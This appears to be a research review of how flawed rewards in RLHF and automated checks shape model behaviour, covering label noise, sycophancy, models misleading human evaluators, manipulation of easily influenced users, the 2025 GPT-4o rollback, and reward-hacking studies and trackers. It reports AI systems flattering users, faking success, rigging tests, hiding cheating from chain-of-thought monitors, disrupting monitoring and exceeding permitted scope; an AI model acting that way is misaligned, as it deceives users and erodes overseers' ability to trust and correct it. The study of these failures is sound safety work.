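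Raters may not remember which response they chose. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wenbin Wu, 2026), 50 people picked the better of two AI responses and then explained their choice on a new page. In four trials per person, the new page showed the response they had rejected and described it as their choice. Participants didn't notice the swap in 91 per cent of these 200 trials. One participant had chosen an explanation of how Lucifer's name became linked to the planet Venus, but then praised the rejected response for its accuracy, although it said that Lucifer is a planet.

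The swap came after the participants had chosen, so it doesn't show that their original choices were careless. They may have remembered the two unfamiliar passages poorly. The participants also agreed with the dataset's existing labels on only 56.1 per cent of pairs, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance, which is a more direct sign that the labels are unstable.

### What wrong labels do to a reward model

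Random errors bring scores closer together without changing their order. Suppose people prefer A to B 73 per cent of the time, which corresponds to a Bradley-Terry gap of about 1. If someone reverses 10 per cent of the labels at random, A wins 0.73 × 0.9 + 0.27 × 0.1, or about 68 per cent of comparisons, and the gap falls to 0.77. With 30 per cent reversed, A wins 59 per cent and the gap is 0.37, and it reaches zero only when half the labels are reversed.

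Wu tested the effect of wrong labels on HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human comparisons from Anthropic, using reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters. The average difference in reward between preferred and rejected answers halved when about 16 per cent of the labels were wrong for the smaller model's training, and about 33 per cent for the larger model's. But reversing 10 per cent of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, so a developer who monitored accuracy alone would probably not notice the errors.

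A developer can make up for a uniform reduction in the gaps by lowering the penalty weight β, but errors concentrated on certain pairs do more damage. When Wu reversed the 30 per cent of pairs with the smallest gaps, the reward signal almost vanished, whereas reversing the 30 per cent with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. Real raters also make most of their mistakes on close pairs, but raters who can't decide would still get about half of those pairs right, so reversing all of them was a harsher test than real disagreement.

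Wrong labels also made the reward models less useful for choosing answers. Wu used each model to pick the best of up to 64 responses, then scored the chosen responses with a reward model trained on the original labels. The benefit of choosing shrank as the share of wrong labels grew, and it was zero at 50 per cent. The scores the faulty models gave to their chosen responses still rose with the number of responses. This was inevitable because the highest of 64 scores can't be lower than the highest of the first 32. A rising proxy score in best-of-n sampling is therefore not evidence of improvement.

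### Preferences for length and agreement

The correlation between the reward models' scores and length also rose, from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 with half of them reversed. However, the paper uses r for the first figure and ρ for the second, which usually denote different measures. When half the labels are reversed, they contain no information about what people like, so the second correlation can't come from the raters. A bias towards long answers may therefore arise in the reward model itself, and cleaner labels would help by giving it something better to learn.

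Raters' own preferences can have the same effect. In 2023 Prasann Singhal and colleagues trained a language model on a reward learned from upvotes on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, and its answers became longer and worse. Wang and colleagues attribute such cases to the detail lost when a single score represents many qualities. Length and polite formatting are easy for a reward model to detect, and a policy can add them more easily than improve its reasoning.

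Sycophancy, telling users what they want to hear rather than what is accurate, is harder to measure because agreeing is often right. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for its source in the helpfulness comparisons of HH-RLHF. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and fitted a model to predict people's choices from those features. The model correctly predicted 71.3 per cent of held-out choices, nearly as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently one of the best predictors that people would prefer an answer. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen.

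No single feature changed the chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, but optimisation can magnify an effect this small. If people prefer the agreeable answer 56 per cent of the time, the Bradley-Terry reward gap is about 0.24. With β at 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of that answer by about 11, so if two answers start out equally likely, the agreeable one ends up at 92 per cent and the other at 8 per cent. This assumes that the reward model learns the bias exactly and the answers are otherwise equally good.

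Some forms of sycophancy increased when Anthropic trained Claude 2 with reinforcement learning, but best-of-n sampling with the reward model from that training reduced others. The model was sycophantic even before reinforcement learning began, so human comparisons can't be the only cause.

Sharma and colleagues then collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote or generated three replies to each: a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a persuasive reply that agreed with the user. Claude 2's reward model scored the agreeing reply above the bare correction 95 per cent of the time. It usually scored the explained correction above the agreeing reply, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeing reply higher 45 per cent of the time. The test was demanding because the researchers had selected each agreeing reply from 4,096 attempts.

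Crowd-workers who could not look anything up also compared the explained corrections with the agreeable replies. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. Their mistakes came from being unable to tell which reply was true, rather than from rewarding flattery, because they did not hold the mistaken beliefs themselves.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis of preference data with a narrower definition that counts agreement as sycophantic only when the user's claim calls for correction or qualification. A language model graded how agreeable each answer was, and its verdict matched that of the majority of three researchers in 92 per cent of 299 test cases. In HH-RLHF, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5 per cent of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9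 per cent, a difference of 10.6 percentage points. The difference was 8.6 points in votes by users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a dataset with raters from five countries.

Much of this preference was for agreement with users who were right, which weakens the claim that raters generally like flattery. But raters in two of the datasets also favoured agreement when users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 points in HH-RLHF. In Community Alignment, the difference was 2.3 points against agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that a reward model could generalise from the valid cases and reward agreement whether or not the user is right.

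They also found sources of sycophancy that involve no human rater. They trained a small Llama model on rubrics that emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy, chosen because a model grader was likely to confuse them with agreement. After 1,000 steps, the model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than one trained on rubrics that de-emphasised those values. In a separate test of 14 models with no further training, placing a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points.

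### Approval without correctness

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured whether training a model on a flawed reward makes people accept more wrong answers, which none of the studies above did. It used two tasks. In one, a model with 7 billion parameters read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, a model of the same size wrote a program to solve a problem, and the program counted as correct if it passed all the problem's tests (34 on average).

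For the reading task, the researchers used two reward models. One had learned from people's judgements of answers and arguments on that task, and the other from general preferences in Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. In a pilot study, evaluators had checked programs with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests of each problem. This reward's correlation with people's verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between two people. For the full set of tests, the correlation was only 0.49.

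The evaluators were 10 students of computing or electronics who knew Python and 35 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. All had passed a trial in which the researchers removed people who were careless or agreed with the model blindly. They had 3 minutes for each answer or 10 minutes for each program, could run the programs on their own tests, and earned more for correct verdicts. They judged answers to 250 questions per task without knowing whether an answer came from the model before or after reinforcement learning.

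Reinforcement learning barely changed how often the models were correct, but people approved their work more often and judged it less accurately:

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
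| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the first row, evaluators did worse than chance after training. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in question difficulty can't explain the increase. Between 71 and 90 per cent of evaluators, depending on the set-up, made more errors after training, so a few gullible people can't explain it either. Evaluators didn't try less hard, since they used the full three minutes on the reading task in both conditions and spent slightly longer on the programs written after training.

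As a control, Wen and colleagues trained the models with a reward for correct answers and had people judge 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell. False positives increased much less than under the flawed rewards. On the reading task, the reward did not encourage good explanations, and evaluators often said they were unsure. On the programming task, evaluators became more confident, and their confidence matched the results better. The control suggests that the flawed rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, made wrong answers more convincing.

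### A dispute over the training set-up

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that errors in the training code caused much of this effect. The code cut each passage to a few hundred tokens. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86 to 88 per cent of the shortened passages did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models were not given the passage, so they could reward a plausible argument but could not check it. In a rerun of the original code, the trained model answered with the same letter about 98 per cent of the time, whatever the question.

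Chandna and colleagues then trained a newer language model with the general reward model, let it reason before answering, and gave both models the whole passage. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, whereas in the original it had fallen slightly, from about 52 to 50 per cent. When they shortened the passages again and hid them from the reward model, but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance. But it did not fall as the reward rose, so the original decline also depended on the older language model or the way it was prompted.

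They did not repeat the human study, and they retrained only one of the three set-ups. They found smaller problems in the programming task, where the code shortened roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited how long the programs could be. They would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect in that task.

The original researchers defend both choices in a reply published with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the critique. They say that many developers shorten inputs to save computing power. They also say they hid the passage from the reward model because people with little time can't check long documents either.

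The reply is partly convincing, because evaluators often lack information and the theorems on partial observability describe what can go wrong when they do. But a developer who wants correct answers would not normally hide the source text from both the policy and the reward model. The control doesn't resolve this objection, because the correct-answer reward came from an answer key and so did not depend on seeing the passage. The human results are still good evidence that optimising a reward that can't detect errors makes those errors harder for people to detect, but they are poor evidence of how often ordinary training has this effect.

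*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar pattern in another setting. After a model was trained on human feedback, more than 80 per cent of its responses received the top satisfaction rating, a reported increase of 48 per cent. On political questions, vague qualifiers became about 9.8 per cent more frequent and unsupported claims about 4.2 per cent more frequent. These figures describe the model's language and don't measure how many false claims people believed.

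### Simulated users who are easily influenced

Companies can also train on ratings from their own users, which cost nothing to collect. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) simulated this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. Language models played the users and gave a thumbs up or down to the answers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model with safety training. The researchers trained the model on these ratings and repeated the process. The conversations were about personal problems, travel bookings, risky decisions and politics.

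When every simulated user rewarded harmful answers, the model learned to give them within a few rounds. It encouraged users' drug use or violence, claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, and agreed with extreme political views. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became more harmful.

Williams and colleagues then made only some users easy to influence in the conversations about personal problems. Even when these users were 2 per cent of the total, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and gave harmful answers almost only to them. Suppose a harmful answer earns 1 from these users and 0 from everyone else, while a good answer earns 0 from these users and 1 from everyone else. A model that gives everyone good answers averages 0.98, while one that gives harmful answers only to these users averages 1. Training can find even this small gain. A reviewer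 who read 100 random conversations would have a 13 per cent chance of seeing none from the affected group.

When 2 per cent of users were easy to influence, the model scored no differently from the original model on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so these tests did not reveal the problem. Adding ordinary safety data to the training improved such scores but barely reduced the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up three-quarters of the total. Using GPT-4o mini to remove harmful conversations before each update worked better in some settings. In the booking task, this stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model instead learned to discourage users from making them.

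Williams and colleagues specified the simulated users' tendencies in the instructions, so the experiment can't show how many real people would reward such answers. They call one of their scenarios unrealistic and rely on the 2 per cent result to argue that a small minority of such users would be enough. Votes in Chatbot Arena give some support, since real users there favoured answers that agreed with invalid moral claims. Chandna and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the simulated-user study, accept that optimising user feedback has already misled people, and a prominent case is the ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025. Paid raters are harder to target individually, because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer.

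### More time, better instructions and other raters

Wen and colleagues' evaluators were non-specialists with only a few minutes, and the study varied neither their time nor their expertise. People can clearly do better on the reading task, since its answer key came from groups of three to five people with no time limit. But the task's reward model was also trained on data from people without a time limit, and training on it still raised false positives by 24 points. Giving raters more time helps little if the reward model doesn't have access to what they checked.

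Selecting better raters has brought little measurable benefit. In Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation work, researchers agreed with one another 73 per cent of the time, only slightly more often than the labellers did. Leaving out the labellers who agreed least with the researchers did not improve the reward model, and low-confidence labels were still worth including. But judging summaries requires no special knowledge, so experts might help more with medical or legal questions. Another option is to help raters find errors, as OpenAI's critic models do.

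Instructions can affect evaluators' judgements, but the evidence is indirect. Ouyang and colleagues told the same labellers to put helpfulness first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The low preference for agreement in Community Alignment may come from its instructions, raters or questions, because all three differ from those of the other datasets. Sharma and colleagues changed only the text given to Claude 2's reward model, adding a request for truthful answers. Selecting answers with this version reduced sycophancy, but left much more than selecting with a perfect judge did. On the hardest misconceptions, even a perfect judge choosing from 4,096 answers by a deliberately sycophantic model found no truthful one in about 25 per cent of cases. The ordinary reward model chose a sycophantic answer in about 75 per cent of cases.

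Replacing people with language models introduces other errors. Wu asked 15 models, including several from 2025, to compare two responses and then calmly told them they had chosen the other one. Nine models almost always corrected this false claim, while the other six accepted it in 4 to 33 per cent of trials. When Wu instead described their choice correctly but pressed them to change it, the typical model did so 91 per cent of the time.

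## Evidence from deployed systems and production training

Experiments with simulated users and small models do not show how real users would respond, or what happens when a developer optimises a reward as hard as a commercial product requires. Deployed systems provide evidence on both. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, so there was no need to simulate how people would rate its answers.

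Evidence from deployed systems and production training is harder to interpret than an experiment. A developer usually changes several parts of training at once and releases one model, so there is no otherwise identical model to compare it with. Ordinary conversation has no known true reward. The developer owns the reward signals, the training data and most of the transcripts, and decides what outsiders can see. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

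### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models on several reward signals at once. When choosing these signals, it considers whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow its published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. The weight of each signal affects how the trained model behaves.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The update combined several changes, including attempts to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

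Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. Such changes can still make the total reward favour agreeable answers when combined. Suppose the total reward puts an accurate answer 1 point ahead of an agreeable one, and each of three changes reduces that lead by 0.4 points. After any two changes, the accurate answer is still 0.2 points ahead, but after all three, the agreeable answer is 0.2 points ahead. If the two answers start out equally likely and the penalty weight β is 0.1, the optimal policy gives the agreeable answer 12 per cent of the time after two changes and 88 per cent after three.

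The update also passed OpenAI's checks before release. It generally did well on the standard test sets, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch focused mostly on direct harm by malicious users. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI gave more weight to those users than to its testers and later called this the wrong decision.

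The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this problem because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which were also the basis of the new reward. If users tend to reward flattery, a model trained on their ratings will do well in a test that counts their ratings. InstructGPT's evaluation had a similar weakness.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

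OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to its approval process. It promised to block launches over problems such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, even when A/B tests look good. It also gave more weight to hands-on testing and planned an optional trial phase for some releases. These changes mostly affect how OpenAI checks a model, but it also said it would refine its training techniques to steer models away from sycophancy. It still considered user ratings useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. In August 2025, OpenAI reported that its next major model, GPT-5, was substantially less sycophantic.

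The rollback is good evidence that the update caused the change in behaviour, since the earlier version gave more balanced answers. But it reversed every part of the update at once, so it can't show how much the ratings contributed. OpenAI said only that the ratings had probably amplified the shift. This is plausible, because other researchers have found a preference for agreement in several sets of human comparisons.

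### A reward model that favoured goblins

In early 2026, several versions of ChatGPT began to mention goblins and gremlins unusually often. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review published by MIRI, recounts OpenAI's explanation. The company's reward model for encouraging a "Nerdy" persona gave higher scores to answers that mentioned such creatures than to similar answers that didn't. Policies trained on those scores learned to mention the creatures more often, and so did new models that OpenAI fine-tuned on some of those policies' answers.

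The cause is clearer here than in the GPT-4o case, because OpenAI could compare the scores of similar answers with and without the creatures. The case also shows that an error can outlast the reward that produced it, because a later model can learn the habit from examples without training on the faulty reward model. A habit less obvious than mentioning goblins, such as slightly overstating confidence, could spread in the same way without anyone noticing.

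Developers have sometimes avoided learned rewards for this reason. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts that DeepSeek chose automatic checks over a neural reward model for R1's reasoning because it had found that neural reward models may suffer from reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning. But even in mathematics and coding, the checks did not cover the readability that people wanted, and R1 tended to mix languages in its reasoning. DeepSeek therefore added a reward for consistent language, which slightly lowered the model's performance but made its reasoning easier for people to read.

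### Wider effects of cheating on automatic checks

Automatic checks can also have loopholes. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of reward hacking in the company's production training environments. According to Rogero's summary, a model that learned to cheat there also became much more likely to deceive, disrupt monitoring systems and sabotage safety research. Further training with human feedback removed the misbehaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

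Another remedy, inoculation prompting, worked better. During training, developers tell the model that reward hacking is acceptable. A model that exploits a faulty test is then following its instructions, so training doesn't reward it for defying them. Developers can still use the exploits to find tests that need repair. Researchers don't fully understand why the method works, and Anthropic recommends it only as one defence among several. Jan Dubiński and colleagues later found that common interventions against this kind of misbehaviour can hide it, so that it reappears only in certain contexts.

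The rewards in Anthropic's study came from automatic checks, not a learned model of human judgement, so the study is only indirect evidence about reward modelling. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns reward, so models should learn to exploit errors in a reward model as they do errors in a test program. If the wider misbehaviour comes from learning to break rules, as the success of inoculation prompting suggests, learning to flatter users should cause less of it than learning to rig tests. Developers plainly don't want tests rigged, but a model may have seen little to indicate that flattery is unwanted.

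Developers can also look for cheating in a model's chain of thought, the working notes that a reasoning model writes before it answers. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI published notes in which models planned to bypass tests they were supposed to pass. A second model can monitor such notes and flag suspicious ones. But when developers make those flags part of the reward, the monitor becomes another proxy that can be exploited, and a model can learn to keep cheating without writing about it.

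### Separating the grader's preferences from the developer's

A model that earns high rewards may be doing what its developers want, or it may be doing whatever it has learned its grader rewards. Both lead to the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, found a way to tell them apart in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They had access to checkpoints, saved copies of a model from different points in training.

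Researchers fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and manuals. The first copy's documents described a grader that favoured list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, and users who favoured ordinary loops. The second copy's documents reversed these preferences. The researchers then measured how often each copy used comprehensions when writing programs. If the first copy used them more than the second, the model was following the grader rather than the users.

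The documents had to give the parties opposing preferences because, in early trials that gave only one party's preferences, models inferred that the others wanted the same thing. The documents also never described how AI models behave, because a model might have imitated such descriptions. To test the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of an open model, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified which party each version had learned to please.

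They then applied it to checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that targeted capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the tendency to side with the grader rose as training went on. The results changed much less when the documents set users, leadership or European law against one another, with no grader involved. This comparison partly makes up for the missing control group, since it suggests that the later checkpoints hadn't just become more responsive to any preference in the documents.

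Another test made the model choose between keeping a promise of honesty to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a task:

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In each case, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as having the opposite preference. The researchers mostly compare such rates by their log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), because a rate already close to 0 or 100 per cent can't go much lower or higher. On this scale, the gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2. The late checkpoint broke the promise nearly as often before seeing any of the documents. The fall to 9 per cent is therefore the striking result, and it suggests that the checkpoint's honesty depended largely on what it had learned about the grader.

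These results don't show how the released o3 would behave, because the checkpoints had no safety training. Højmark and colleagues also can't rule out an unnoticed difference between the documents about each party. But the results suggest that when developers correct a faulty reward, the model may learn that the grader now prefers something else without changing its tendency to follow the grader.

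### Cheating in evaluations and in everyday use

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models from several developers that exploited bugs in scoring code or subverted the task set-up. The models disavowed such strategies when asked, so they had not simply misunderstood what users wanted. Instructions had little effect in one set of trials that Rogero reproduces. Models cheated in 80 per cent of attempts both with the original prompt and when it added "Please do not cheat." The rate was 70 per cent when the prompt told them not to reward hack, and 95 per cent when it asked them to use only methods that the task's designer had probably intended. All four rates are multiples of 5 per cent, so each may rest on only about 20 attempts, and the differences between them could be chance.

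In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents' main motive seemed to be understanding how the test's scorer worked, and that many of the agents involved had been given impossible tasks by mistake. In 2018, Leike and colleagues had called the known examples of reward tampering somewhat contrived, but this one was not designed as a demonstration. Because it happened during an evaluation, it shows a tendency the agents already had but not how training produced it.

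METR's investigation was unusually independent but limited. Its three investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and over a thousand long transcripts to read, and they left much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but the investigators said it had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise.

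Agents also mislead people in ordinary work. Transluce, a research organisation, examined transcripts of real coding sessions for false claims of success and attempts to weaken monitoring or review. Rogero reports that Transluce found high rates of both in one collection, and that nearly 2 per cent of the sessions contained severe cases. The transcripts show what users encounter, but not which rewards produced this behaviour.

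### Reward-hacking rates across developers

On 1 December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched a public tracker that compares models from different developers. Its test of reward hacking uses 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, with five repetitions of each variant. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, the test checks whether agents tamper with a scorer, reach a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or cross a boundary they should respect. For example, one agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

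| Model | Rate of reward hacking |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0–19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four models with publicly available parameters | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, which draws on reporting by TechCrunch, gives the same figures for the leading and trailing models. If each scenario has a single variant, a model makes 125 attempts, and 0.8 per cent is just one of them. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. The order of the best models may therefore be chance, but the gap between them and Gemini 3.8 Flash is far too large for that.

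Gray Swan's definition is also broader than some others. It covers the agent that deleted another team's file, though that agent may have been careless rather than trying to raise a score. Gray Swan funds its own public tests and has a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

Earlier comparisons found some of the same differences with other tasks. In May 2026, *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* reported the highest rates of specification gaming for Grok 4 and the lowest for Claude models. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 models on tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. The rates ranged from 0 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9 per cent for a version of DeepSeek-R1. The tasks differ from Gray Swan's, so the figures can't be compared directly. But Claude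 models had low rates in all three comparisons, so that result is unlikely to come from one peculiar set of tasks.

Both earlier studies link reinforcement learning to more hacking. The evidence about general capability is less consistent. Rogero cites one study in which more capable models hacked more, except for OpenAI's GPT models, and another with the same pattern except for Claude. A third found that more capable models hacked less. Developers also use different training tasks, graders and safety training, and comparing finished products can't separate the effects of these differences from the effect of capability.

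### What developers report about grading

Developers publish some of their own measurements in system cards, which describe how they tested a model. In the card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI (2026) defines metagaming as reasoning about how the model will be graded, rewarded or monitored. Oversight gaming is a special case in which the model acts on that reasoning and undermines the intended meaning of the evaluation result. For example, a model that guesses it is being tested is metagaming even if it does the task properly. It is also gaming oversight if it uses that guess to produce a misleading result.

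OpenAI revised the card to stress that its measure covers only metagaming that appears in the model's chain of thought. Such a measure can substantially undercount the behaviour. In tests designed to elicit metagaming, Højmark and colleagues found that two o3 checkpoints wrote about the grader in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts but took final actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 per cent.

Anthropic has also looked for signs of grader awareness that models do not put in writing. Højmark and colleagues, citing its system card for Claude Opus 4.8, report that a monitor of the model's internal activity found such signs in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, including cases where neither the prompt nor the model's notes mentioned grading. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic found that the model represented easily exploited environments differently from others, and that the difference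 grew during training. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell, which suggests that some of the reward had depended on tracking the grader.

After the July incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model exceeds its permitted scope when a task is difficult or impossible. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards did so in 48.2 per cent of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. This could be a real improvement, but a company that designs a test around a known failure may also train the next model on similar cases. A model might also behave well because it recognises the test. Højmark and colleagues recorded GPT-5.5 identifying a conflict between users and a grader as a test and then siding with the users. Gray Swan's low rate for GPT-6.2 Astra is some independent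 evidence of improvement, though for a later version.

### Faulty tasks or strong optimisation

Many of these failures began with a correctable mistake, such as an impossible task, a reward model that favoured references to goblins or the lack of a test for sycophancy. This supports the view that reward hacking is mainly an engineering problem. NIST, the US standards agency, advises developers to design training tasks carefully so that unintended solutions don't earn high rewards. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, argue that tests for agents must be secure by design. They identified eight recurring kinds of flaw in past cases and built a system that uses coding agents to search for them in other tests. Differences between models also support the engineering view. Claude Opus 5.5's rate in Gray Swan's test was less than a third of Opus 5's, so a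 high rate is evidently not inevitable for a capable model.

Others think that hard optimisation of any proxy will keep producing such failures, as the overoptimisation experiments on language models would suggest. When developers of Alibaba's Qwen models blocked certain actions on GitHub during training, their agents tried other commands to get around the block. The developers found that monitoring and penalising known patterns of cheating reduced cheating but didn't eliminate it. They expect the problem to grow as coding agents become too capable for automatic checks to assess their work reliably. Rogero also reports Thaman's finding that models which don't cheat on standard tasks may do so on harder ones.

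The two views differ most about what should happen after faulty tasks are repaired. If those tasks are the main cause of cheating, it should stay rare as training continues on the repaired versions, whereas if strong optimisation is the main cause, new exploits should appear, perhaps after a longer search. The Qwen agents' workarounds are some evidence for the second prediction. The fall in cheating rates between model versions fits the first, but developers change both the tasks and the amount of training between versions.

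Fixing a flawed reward also looks more promising for code than for conversation. A developer who finds that a program passes its tests without working can write a better test, because people agree on what the program should do. With GPT-4o, the user ratings and most of the tests looked good, and the only warning before launch came from a few testers who couldn't say exactly what was wrong.
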